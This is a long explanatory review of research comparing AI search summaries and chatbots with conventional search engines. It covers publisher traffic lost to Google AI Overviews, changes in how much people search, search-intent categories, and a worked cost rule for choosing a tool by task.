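When a question has no agreed answer, a person can also come away with a narrower view than a list of search results would have given them. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), an early test of this, found that participants asked more one-sided questions with a conversational search tool than with a conventional search engine, and that a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made this worse. The language models in the experiment are now old, but the finding is mostly about what people choose to ask. Two years later, Mittal and colleagues saw a similar narrowing on a much less contentious subject.

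*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 people looked at mock search pages on publicly debated topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either the benefits or the harms of the topic. People who read a summary reported attitudes closer to its position than people who saw only the results did. The difference was larger when the summary was at the top of the page, where Google puts its AI Overviews.

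In the debate study, by contrast, the tool made no visible difference to people's opinions:

| Opinion afterwards | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 68% |
| Stronger | 16% | 18% |
| Weaker | 12% | 11% |
| Reversed | 5% | 3% |

These results are more consistent than they first appear. In the mock pages, the researchers wrote the summary to favour one side, and readers could not ask it questions. In the debate study, people steered the conversation themselves, and the instruction to list arguments for both sides worked against one-sidedness. A person who only asks an assistant whether social media harms teenagers has no such instruction. Asking for the best case against the first answer takes one more message, but in the second car experiment, people who saw no coloured warnings seldom followed up even when the first answer was wrong.

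## Clicks, visits and which tool people open

Website owners have blamed AI Overviews for lost visits since Google launched them in the United States in May 2024. Comparing traffic before and after the launch cannot show whether the overviews caused the losses, because people's habits, Google's ranking and competing products changed over the same period. An experiment in early 2026 avoided this problem by hiding the overviews from some people and not others.

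### Hiding the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, studied 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only those whose browsing history showed regular use of Google and a range of other sites. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026.

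The extension assigned people to three groups at random. It left Google unchanged for 396 people. It removed every AI Overview for another 374 and moved the rest of the page up to fill the gap. It sent every search by the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational page. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one, so their opinions of AI are unlikely to have affected how they behaved.

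The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview, even for searches where the extension hid it, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without the overview. An organic click is a click on an unpaid result that leads to another site, and a zero-click search has no such click.

| | Overviews visible | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, where Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
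| Zero-click searches, where Google produced an overview | 72% | 54% |
| Organic clicks per search, where it did not | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches, where it did not | 50% | 47% |

The headline figures in the April 2026 draft follow from the top half of the table:

fall in organic clicks = (0.61 − 0.38) ÷ 0.61 = 38%

rise in zero-click searches = (0.72 − 0.54) ÷ 0.54 = 33%

The researchers revised the paper in June. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the new version reports a 39.8% fall in organic clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches. On searches that produced no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected, because the extension had nothing to hide. Those searches also show that zero-click searches are common without an AI summary, such as when people look up tomorrow's weather or see poor results and retype the query.

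The effect on all of a person's searches is smaller, because Google produced an overview for only about 42% of them. People who saw overviews and stayed for the full two weeks made about 51 organic clicks each, and those whose overviews were hidden made about 60. The difference is roughly 15%, with a wide margin of error.

Nearly all of the lost clicks came from searches where the overview was at the top of the page. There, hiding it raised organic clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Where the overview was lower down, hiding it made no difference (0.68 against 0.69). Google decides where to put the overview, so the searches with a lower one may be of a different kind. The page ranked first lost the most clicks. People clicked on it in 12% of searches with an overview above it, and in 23% when the overview was hidden. Clicks on advertisements were about two per hundred searches in both groups,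 but they are so rare that a modest change would be hard to detect.

### Satisfaction without the summaries

At the end of the two weeks, both groups rated Google Search about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding things. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visits away from publishers without a measurable gain for users.

This is good evidence that two weeks without overviews did not make people noticeably less happy with Google, but weaker evidence that the overviews are useless. People were rating two weeks in which they made about 98 searches, fewer than half of which would have had an overview. Someone who took 20 seconds to find a film's release date on a linked page, when an overview would have given it in five, would probably not remember this when filling in a survey. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026),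 the registered plan for the experiment, lists time spent on the search page as one of the main outcomes, but the April draft gives no result for it.

The survey also cannot show whether people got the right answer. Anyone who believed a false claim, whether from an overview or a linked page, would not have known it was false and would have been just as satisfied.

### Why the AI Mode results are exploratory

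People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, against 0.52 for those who saw Google as usual. They also rated their satisfaction more than a point lower out of five. But many more of them dropped out, some by uninstalling the extension and others by adding a second one that brought back a plain page of links.

When more people leave one group than another, the groups are no longer comparable. Suppose half of 100 people usually make 0.8 clicks per search and the other half make 0.3, for an average of 0.55. If 30 of the heavy clickers leave because they dislike AI Mode, the average among those who remain falls to 0.44, although nobody has changed their behaviour. The researchers therefore treat this part of the experiment as exploratory. The satisfaction scores probably understate the dislike of AI Mode, because the people who disliked it most had the most reason to leave.

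A later experiment seems to have avoided the problem. Wang, Gleason and colleagues recruited 1,100 American Chrome users and sent one group to AI Mode for a week, according to Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both*. They found no evidence of extra dropout. The share of searches that led to a click on an outside site fell by 18.8 percentage points, and people started about three search sessions a day instead of four. Use of Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo rose by 11.2 points.

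Of the 309 people in that group who answered an open question, 47 said they had trouble reaching particular websites. One complained that when they typed in a site's name, AI Mode described the site instead of taking them there. The extension forced these people to use AI Mode, raising its share of their searches from 0.6% before the experiment to 94.7%. People who choose AI Mode for a question that suits it may like it better.

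### Pew's browsing data

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the 91,121 visits to Google results pages in the Pew Research Center's browsing records from March 2025. These records are also the source of the finding that people almost never click the links inside an overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

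The study did not assign overviews at random, so the pages with and without them answered different queries. Longer queries and questions, which are more likely to bring up an overview, might get fewer clicks anyway. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query and each person's habits, but they make no claim about cause. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after people had visited them, so some pages recorded as having an overview may not have had one at the time of the visit.

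In the 2026 experiment, searches that would have shown an overview drew 0.61 clicks when overviews were hidden, close to the 0.66 for other searches. This suggests that differences between the two groups of queries would have biased a simple comparison like Pew's only slightly in that sample. Google raised a similar concern about bias in Pew's figures, calling the methodology flawed and the set of queries skewed.

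Pew's click rates are much lower than those in the experiment. Pew counted only the next page a person visited, whereas the experiment counted every click from the results page. The experiment's participants were also active desktop users screened for regular browsing.

### English Wikipedia

Google's overviews reached the United States months before Germany and France, which gave researchers another way to estimate their effect. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, from December 2023 to December 2024. It also compares English articles with their French versions.

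| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | Before May 2024 | From May 2024 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | 0.843 |
| German | 624 | 557 | 0.892 |

Visits to both versions fell, so the researchers attribute to the overviews only the extra fall in English:

0.843 ÷ 0.892 = 0.945, or about 5.5% fewer visits

The paper's published estimates are losses of 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Xu and colleagues quote a loss of about 15% from an earlier version of the paper, which the revision of 27 October 2026 replaces.

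The 5% average includes many readers who never saw an overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss came from American readers, their visits from search would have fallen by about 14% (5.45 ÷ 0.40). Google also showed overviews for only some searches in 2024. Unlike in the browser experiment, anything else that affected English readers differently from German or French ones after May 2024 would be counted as an effect of the overviews. For example, if Americans took up ChatGPT faster than Germans did that year, some of the lost visits would be due to ChatGPT.

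### Google's reply

In August 2025 Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that the volume of clicks to websites was "relatively stable" and that reports of steep falls used flawed methods. Google also argues that clicks made after reading an overview are of higher quality, because those visitors spend longer on the page and are more likely to buy something.

The total number of clicks Google sends to websites can stay stable even if overviews cut clicks by 40% on affected searches, because the total also depends on how many searches people make. If overviews cut clicks by 15% across all searches while the number of searches grew by 18%, the total would not change (0.85 × 1.18 = 1.00). Websites would receive as many visits as before, but fewer than they would have had without overviews. The experiment found no sign that overviews lead people to search more. People who saw them made about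 five more searches in two weeks than people who didn't, a difference well within the margin of error.

The June revision tested the claim about quality. If overviews mainly removed short, pointless visits, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds or how long they stayed. They did not measure purchases, so Google could still be right about those, but it has published no data that would let outsiders check.

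### Assistants need the pages that lose visits

Both AI Overviews and chat-based assistants write their answers from pages that other people paid to produce. Many of those people earn money only when someone visits. Xu and colleagues found advertising on 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited. The true share is higher, because they counted social media and video pages they had not read as having no advertising.

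One concern is a feedback loop in which publishers lose visits, earn less and produce less. AI Overviews would then have fewer good pages to draw on and would rely more on social media posts, which would make the answers worse.

The evidence for lost visits is strong, but the evidence for the rest of the loop is patchy. Individual cases are hard to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider lost 55% of its visits from search between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff. That period began before ChatGPT existed and two years before AI Overviews launched, so AI cannot account for all of the decline. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite firmer evidence from research showing that people asked fewer questions on the programming site Stack Overflow after ChatGPT launched. Language models learn from pages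 of questions and answers like these.

Reddit may be an exception. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares ordinary Reddit communities with adult ones, which AI Overviews do not cite. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's summary, overviews increased the numbers of comments and commenters. Reddit rarely ranks near the top of ordinary results but is among the sources that overviews cite most, so it had more to gain from citations than Wikipedia, which already ranked high. The paper also reports that the benefit shrank after Google extended AI Mode to most of Reddit's users in August 2025.

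Britain's competition regulator ordered Google in June 2026 to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features and to link clearly to the content it uses. Google has up to nine months to comply. In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Agarwal and Sen argue that an opt-out alone would not bring visits back. If one newspaper withdraws its article, Google can write the overview from another's, and the summary still appears above the links to both. Links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8% of clicks in their data, so being cited makes up for few of the lost visits.

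ChatGPT sends even fewer visitors to other websites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used records of American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025, and found a visit to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. In these records, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it to another site.

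Not every ChatGPT session replaces a search. Someone who asks it to shorten a letter has no reason to visit a website and would not have used Google for that. Most answers also contain no link. Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?* reports that 6.8% of ChatGPT prompts produced a citation in May 2026, up from about 1.6% in June 2025. Similarweb sells web traffic data and a tool for tracking how brands appear in AI answers.

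Shi and colleagues found that reference works, software tools and academic sites received a larger share of visits from ChatGPT than of visits from Google, while the share going to sites funded by advertising was 27.5 percentage points smaller. Publishers that rely on advertising therefore lose visits when a reader moves from Google to ChatGPT, both because fewer sessions lead to any visit and because a smaller share of those visits goes to them.

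### Whether people search less after they start using a chatbot

Marketing researchers Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht followed 2,041 American desktop users who took up ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard during 2022 and 2023. They counted someone as an adopter after at least one visit a week for three weeks in a row, and compared adopters with people who adopted a chatbot later. According to UCLA Anderson Review, adopters' use of search engines did not change for about 20 weeks. It then fell by 21.7% from its earlier average. Searches containing words such as "how" or "why" fell sharply, while searches for the name of a website held steady. The researchers think people needed those months to learn which questions a chatbot could handle.

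People may start using a chatbot because something else in their lives has changed. A student who finishes a dissertation might start using ChatGPT for job applications in the same month that they stop searching for sources. Comparing earlier adopters with later ones reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,008 households that took up ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025. Their use of search engines rose for about a month, then fell to about 39% below its earlier average after 20 to 30 weeks. The researchers then studied a change whose date households did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. The researchers compared households that already used ChatGPT without an account, and so gained the feature that day, with households that had used Google's Gemini.

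The paper reports no clear overall change in searches, though an earlier version reported a fall of 9.4%, which Search Engine Journal and others have quoted. Households that had searched little before cut their searches by 3.71 a week, or 35.8%, while heavy searchers showed no reliable change. Heavy searchers had used search engines more to reach social media and adult sites, which a written answer can't replace.

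Iannelli and Ai avoided estimating the number of searches. They work for Scrunch AI, which helps brands appear in AI answers and so has a commercial interest in how much assistants matter. Their data come from a panel of people in the United States and Britain who agreed to have their browsing recorded in February 2026. The company does not disclose the panel's size. They grouped each person's activity into sessions, starting a new one after 30 minutes of inactivity.

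On average, 34.1% of people's sessions with an assistant included no search or other web page, while 19.5% of their search sessions led to no other page. People visited web pages before turning to the assistant in 45.5% of assistant sessions and afterwards in 38.9%. For search engines, the figures were 46.7% before and 60.2% after. This suggests that people often find things with a search engine and then ask an assistant about them.

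The order of events is weak evidence of purpose, because someone might read the news and then ask ChatGPT for a recipe. An assistant session with no web page visits could mean that the answer was enough or that the person gave up. The shares also depend on how the researchers define a session. When each session was counted equally, assistant-only sessions made up 46.9% of the total with a 15-minute limit and 29.2% with a 60-minute limit. The data do not include phone app use.

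### Almost nobody leaves, and people can still search less

Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users also used Google in September 2025. The share was the same in May 2026, although visits to AI platforms had grown by 70% in a year. Similarweb argues that people are using AI in addition to search rather than as a replacement for it.

Similarweb's 95% figure is the share of ChatGPT users who also use Google, and the company acknowledges that it cannot be used to tell how many of a person's questions have moved to ChatGPT. Suppose 100 people who each make 30 Google searches a week start using ChatGPT. If five of them stop using Google and the other 95 cut down to 20 searches a week, the overlap is 95%, but total Google searches fall by 37%, from 3,000 to 1,900. A person who asks ChatGPT every question and uses Google once a month to find a bank's login page still counts as a Google user.

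The share of ChatGPT users who also use Google has almost no room to rise. Search Engine Land's *Nearly all ChatGPT users still rely on Google* mentions a separate estimate that about 95% of people use a traditional search engine. If that is right, ChatGPT users are as likely to use one as anybody else. The headline figure also doesn't quite match the underlying counts in Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Isn’t Replacing Google, It’s Layering On Top*, which gives 461 million Google users among ChatGPT's 494 million, or 93%.

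In August 2025, only 14.3% of Google users visited ChatGPT, a much smaller share than that of ChatGPT users who visited Google. If those Google users had previously searched as much as everyone else and then cut their searches by the 21.7% that Padilla and colleagues measured, total searches would have fallen by only about 3% (0.143 × 0.217). Growth elsewhere could easily hide a drop of that size.

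| Researchers | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Padilla and colleagues | Searches by people who took up a chatbot in 2022–2023 | Down 21.7%, starting after about 20 weeks |
| Shi and colleagues | Searches by households that took up ChatGPT in 2024–2025 | Up for about a month, then down by about 39% |
| Shi and colleagues | Searches by existing users who gained web search in February 2025 | No clear change overall, down 35.8% among light searchers |
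| Iannelli and Ai | Order of searches, pages and chats in a session | People use both, often search first |
| Similarweb | Share of ChatGPT users who also use Google | 95% in both September 2025 and May 2026 |

These results do not contradict one another. In a single set of records, Shi and colleagues found that the share of households using Google in a given month stayed near 49%, while new ChatGPT users searched less. The results also depend heavily on the period studied. Padilla and colleagues' participants used chatbots that mostly could not search the web, and Shi and colleagues' data end in July 2025, when AI Mode was only months old.

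### The owners' own figures

Google and OpenAI both report rapid growth. In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and that AI Mode had passed 1 billion within its first year. He also said that people who use the AI features search more, but Google gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not explain what counts as a search in AI Mode. If each follow-up question counts as one, a single conversation could add several searches to the total.

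OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. Shi and colleagues, who cite the announcement, note that OpenAI's figure counts only requests that trigger a web search, so it excludes requests to write letters or code and questions the model answers without searching. The report they cite does not say where the figure for Google came from. The European Commission had already decided in August that ChatGPT was large enough to regulate as a search engine.

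The newer figure of one in five cannot be compared directly with the older visit counts. Similarweb counted 5.8 billion visits to ChatGPT in August 2025 and 83.8 billion to Google, or about one to 14. One visit to either site can include many requests, and people visit Google for many things besides asking questions. Much of the difference between the two ratios could therefore come from what each company counted, and the rest from fifteen months of growth.

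## Which tool suits which search task

OpenAI's figure, a fifth of Google's search volume, could mean a fifth of every kind of search, or most of one kind and almost none of another. Searches differ enough that one tool could be clearly better for some kinds and useless for others.

### Kinds of search

Researchers still sort searches with a scheme that Andrei Broder set out in *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), based on work at AltaVista, a leading search engine before Google. Broder asked what the person was trying to do:

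- In a navigational search, the person wants to reach a particular site, as with "Greyhound Bus".
- In an informational search, they want information that they assume is on one or more web pages, as with "normocytic anemia".
- In a transactional search, they want to do something on a site, such as buy a product or download a file.

Broder surveyed 3,190 AltaVista users in 2001 and classified 400 queries from its query log by hand. Navigational searches made up 24.5% of the survey and 20% of the log sample. Informational searches made up less than half of each. The mix has surely changed since, but people still search for their bank by name, and a written answer adds little to such a search. Broder also warned that inferring intent from the words of a query is "usually a wild guess".

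The definition of an informational search assumed that a page with the information already existed. That assumption fails for the household comparing two cars' running costs. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023) therefore proposes a fourth kind of search, the synthetic search, for requests that a system can meet only by composing something new.

Lichtenegger, Urman and Hannák (2025), in *Rethinking Search Intent*, tested whether Broder's three kinds of search also describe chatbot use. They asked 82 people to review their last three search engine sessions and last three chatbot sessions, and to explain what they had wanted. Informational searches dominated on both, but navigational searches were almost absent from the chatbots. Some chatbot sessions fitted none of the three kinds because people had asked the chatbot to do a task.

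The researchers' final version, published in 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, covers both tools. Iannelli and Ai summarise its three intents as seeking knowledge, guidance or an output. The car buyers might ask how a hybrid engine works, ask which of the two cars to buy, or request a finished table of costs over five years. A ranked search engine can serve the first request well and the second with some effort from the buyers. For the third, it can at best find a blank template or a calculator.

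### Where Google puts a written answer

Google judges whether a search suits a written answer each time it decides whether to show an AI Overview. Google says it shows one when the overview would add something to the ordinary results and Google is confident of the quality. It does not publish the criteria, so researchers have to infer them from the results.

In the audit by Xu and colleagues, Google showed overviews for 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries. The rate was higher for questions starting with "how" (84.3%) or "why" (73.4%) than for those starting with "who" (47.9%) or "did" (39.8%). It also rose with query length, from 3.4% for two words to 58.1% for six or more. Google seems to favour written answers for explanations over quick facts, perhaps because its older fact boxes already handle many of the latter.

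The overall rate varies enormously between studies:

| Queries | Date | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Trending queries, half of them about sport (Xu and colleagues) | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| All Google searches by a panel of Americans (Chapekis and colleagues) | March 2025 | 18% |
| Searches by American desktop users (Agarwal and Sen) | January–February 2026 | About 42% |
| Representative real searches (Grossman and colleagues) | December 2025 | 51.5% |
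| Medical questions, typically 31 words long (Agnoli and colleagues) | September 2026 | 96.4% |

Most of this range comes from the choice of queries. Only 7.6% of the trending queries were questions, which gives the overall rate directly:

0.076 × 64.7% + 0.924 × 9.5% = 13.7%

If only question wording affected how often overviews appeared, 59% of the desktop users' searches would have had to be questions to produce a rate of 42%, which seems far too many. Ordinary searches without a question word must therefore trigger overviews much more often than trending ones do, probably because so many trending queries are just names of teams and celebrities.

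Grossman and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly by turning 1,000 questions into keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call". The share that drew an overview fell from 86.2% to 76.5%, a much smaller gap than in the trending audit. What a person wants to know seems to matter more than whether they phrase it as a question. Shopping keywords such as "star lamp projector galaxy" drew an overview 17.4% of the time, compared with 94.6% for requests to explain something complicated.

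Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. The 18% and 42% figures both come from real searches by Americans, but ten months apart, and Google expanded the feature in between. The two panels also recruited people differently, so the growth could be smaller than it looks.

Overviews appeared for 7.5% of trending political queries in one study and 93.8% of political queries in the other. Google says it limits them on sensitive and fast-moving topics, which might explain the low figure, but caution that varies this much between queries gives readers little protection.

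This is evidence of where Google thinks a written answer helps, but weaker evidence that people are better off with one, because Google also benefits when people stay on its page. The high rate of overviews for medical questions suggests that the risk of a harmful mistake does little to stop Google from showing them.

### What people choose for themselves

Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy that studies how people use software, observed people choosing between chatbots and search engines for real tasks. Josh Brown and Maria Rosala reported the results in *GenAI for Complex Questions, Search for Critical Facts* (2026). People used a chatbot when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted, had several requirements to meet at once, or needed to combine many sources. They used a search engine when they wanted accuracy, control and sources they trusted.

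Many of the tasks came with a budget, a deadline or a location. According to extracts from the consultancy's work in *Intent-Based Outcome Specification*, such conditions are hard to fit into an ordinary query, especially several at once. A beginner may also not know the right term to search for, but a chatbot will accept a clumsy description of the problem.

The pattern is sensible, but it describes preferences, which can be mistaken. People who want accuracy may do no better with a list of results if they trust the first one. The consultancy's earlier study, from 2025, had just nine participants. According to Search Engine Land, none relied on AI alone, and even heavy users of AI still checked things on Google or visited the pages.

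The choice may also depend on how far someone has got with a task, since people tend to visit web pages after using a search engine but before turning to an assistant. Iannelli and Ai found this same order for shopping, news, reference, programming and leisure sites, though they could assign fewer than a quarter of sessions to any of these subjects.

Lund, Warren and Teel (2026), in *Measuring university students' satisfaction with traditional search engines and generative AI tools*, surveyed 236 students at American universities. On a scale from 0 (never satisfied) to 4 (always satisfied), search engines averaged 3.12 and AI tools 2.11. A statistical method then sorted the students into two groups:

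| Group | Share of students | Search engines | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer search engines | 41% | 3.48 | 1.08 |
| Satisfied with both | 59% | 2.88 | 2.82 |

Lund and colleagues point out that no third group liked AI and disliked search engines, and conclude that students add AI to their existing tools. They may be right, but this grouping method produces as many groups as the researchers ask for. With two groups, a few students who had given up on search engines would be placed in the second and go unnoticed.

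International students were 0.82 points more satisfied with AI than other students, after allowing for other differences. Some probably value explanations in simpler English. Students who used AI more often were also more satisfied with it, though satisfaction could equally be the reason they used it more. The sample leaned towards computing and the natural sciences. The survey is also little help in matching tools to tasks, because its scores combine job hunting, coursework, study, weather and news. A student who loves AI for coursework but never uses it for the weather would get a middling score.

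### Weighing time against errors

A simple rule can do some of that matching:

expected cost = time spent + chance of an uncaught error × loss if it happens

Only uncaught errors count towards the loss, because a person who notices a mistake can spend some extra time looking again. Measuring the loss in minutes makes it comparable with the time spent searching. For example, someone who drives to a shop after relying on the wrong opening hours might lose 40 minutes.

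Here is an example with invented figures. Both tools give a person a wrong answer 9% of the time. An assistant's user takes 2 minutes and notices one wrong answer in ten, which leaves an uncaught error 8.1% of the time. A search engine's user takes 6 minutes, sees several sources and notices half the wrong answers, which leaves 4.5%. The two cost the same when:

2 + 0.081 × loss = 6 + 0.045 × loss

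loss = 4 ÷ 0.036 = about 111 minutes

The assistant is a better choice than the search engine only if a mistake would waste less than about 111 minutes. When the possible mistake is getting the wrong opening hours, the expected total time is 5.2 minutes with the assistant and 7.8 minutes with the search engine.

Easy checking changes this a great deal. Suppose the assistant links to a page where the fact is easy to find, so that one extra minute lets its user catch half the errors too:

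| Method | Time | Uncaught errors | Cost if an error loses 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 600 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, unchecked | 2 min | 8.1% | 2.8 | 6.9 | 50.6 |
| Assistant, checked | 3 min | 4.5% | 3.5 | 5.7 | 30.0 |
| Search engine | 6 min | 4.5% | 6.5 | 8.7 | 33.0 |

Using the assistant and checking its answer is now better than using the search engine, however much time an error would waste. The extra minute of checking is worthwhile if an error would waste more than about 28 minutes (1 ÷ 0.036). But if checking took more than four minutes, because the link led to a long report or to nothing useful, the user would do better to start with the search engine.

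The threshold is also very sensitive to the error rates. If the search engine's users missed errors 7% of the time instead of 4.5%, the threshold would rise from 111 minutes to about six hours. If they missed more errors than the assistant's users did, the assistant would be the better choice however large the loss. Since the error rates of search engine users are mostly unknown, the rule is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for calculating which tool is better.

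### Seven tasks

| Task | Better-supported design | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a known site | List | Consistent, but mostly from people's habits |
| Single fact | Written answer with links | Good on accuracy, missing for people using a list |
| Breaking news | List | Thin, because the tests had no human readers |
| Comparison with several conditions | Written answer with links | Strongest, from several experiments |
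| Open browsing | Both | Mainly one experiment, on one catalogue |
| Contested question | Both | Mixed |
| Medical decision | List, by a small margin | One large trial, with 2024 models |

An assistant saves no time when someone is looking for a site they already know. A person who wants their bank's login page needs one link, and a paragraph about the bank only delays them. A convincing fake page could also cost them their savings. Lichtenegger and colleagues found that few people use chatbots for such searches. People whom researchers moved to AI Mode complained about losing this kind of search.

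The written answer is usually the better choice for a single fact, because the loss from a wrong answer is small. But the time saved can also be small. If the first extract on the results page already shows the answer, the assistant might save only 15 seconds, and with the same invented error rates the threshold drops to about seven minutes. It is still safe to take the year a film came out from a summary, but the last day to appeal against a parking fine is worth checking on the council's page.

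An assistant's error rate is less predictable on breaking news because its search may not have found the latest report. Good chatbots did well on multiple-choice questions about same-day news but often accepted a false detail in the question. The dates in a list of search results make an outdated report easier to spot. Google does show its AI summaries for some big stories. Xu and colleagues found them on 32.1% of trending queries on the day of the Artemis II launch, more than twice the average. A written answer is safer a few days later, once outlets have corrected their early reports.

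An assistant saves the most work in the car comparison. In the SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, it saved 1.8 minutes per decision. Its users also made slightly fewer mistakes on the ordinary pairs, so it was the better choice there however serious a mistake would be. On the pair with the wrong measurement, they were 46 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong car, so the assistant was worth using only if avoiding that mistake was worth less than four minutes of their time (1.8 ÷ 0.46).

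A household choosing a car should let the assistant compare the options, then check the few numbers that decide the choice. If the hybrid would save £600 a year on fuel, the mileage figures and insurance quotes are worth checking, but a £10 difference in servicing is not. This works only if the assistant shows its figures and links each one to a source.

The rule fits open browsing badly, because there is no wrong answer to catch and people may enjoy the time they spend looking. The risk is that they miss a better option. In Allu and Kagan's ticket experiment, people with nothing particular in mind did worse with chat alone, yet the Nielsen Norman Group found that people with vague ideas tend to choose chatbots. The two groups may be vague in different ways. A chatbot is good at finding the right words for someone who can describe a strange noise in their car but doesn't know the name of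 the part, whereas someone who wants a fun evening needs to see what is on. A list they can scan, with a chat box beside it, serves both.

On contested questions, people disagree about what counts as an error, so the main risk is that readers see too narrow a range of views. Chatbot users in the debate experiment came up with as many new arguments as search users did, but their instructions asked for both sides. A third of Google's overviews on debate questions, however, opened by taking a side. A summary of the main positions above a list of pages that argue for them would let readers check whether the summary represents each side fairly. This design is a reasonable inference from the studies, but none of them tested it.

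For a medical decision, the possible loss is so large that the time spent searching hardly matters. If a mistake causes a week of illness (10,080 minutes), the invented error rates make the expected loss about six hours greater with the unchecked assistant than with the search engine. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people without an assistant were better at identifying conditions but no better at deciding what to do. This slightly favours the search engine, but neither tool did well enough to rely on for a frightening symptom.

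Health questions pose a further difficulty for assistants. Describing symptoms fully gets a person better advice but makes the question longer, and Agnoli and colleagues found that questions averaged 73.5 words when the overview had no links, against 40.5 words when it had them. Overviews also lacked links more often when the physicians' marking schemes were longer (10.6% for the longest schemes, 4.2% for the shortest). The people who most need to check an answer may therefore be less likely to get links to check it with. They can still describe everything to the assistant, ask which warning signs would change its advice, and look those up on a health service's own site. If the symptoms could be an emergency, calling a doctor or an emergency line is better than comparing the two tools' results.
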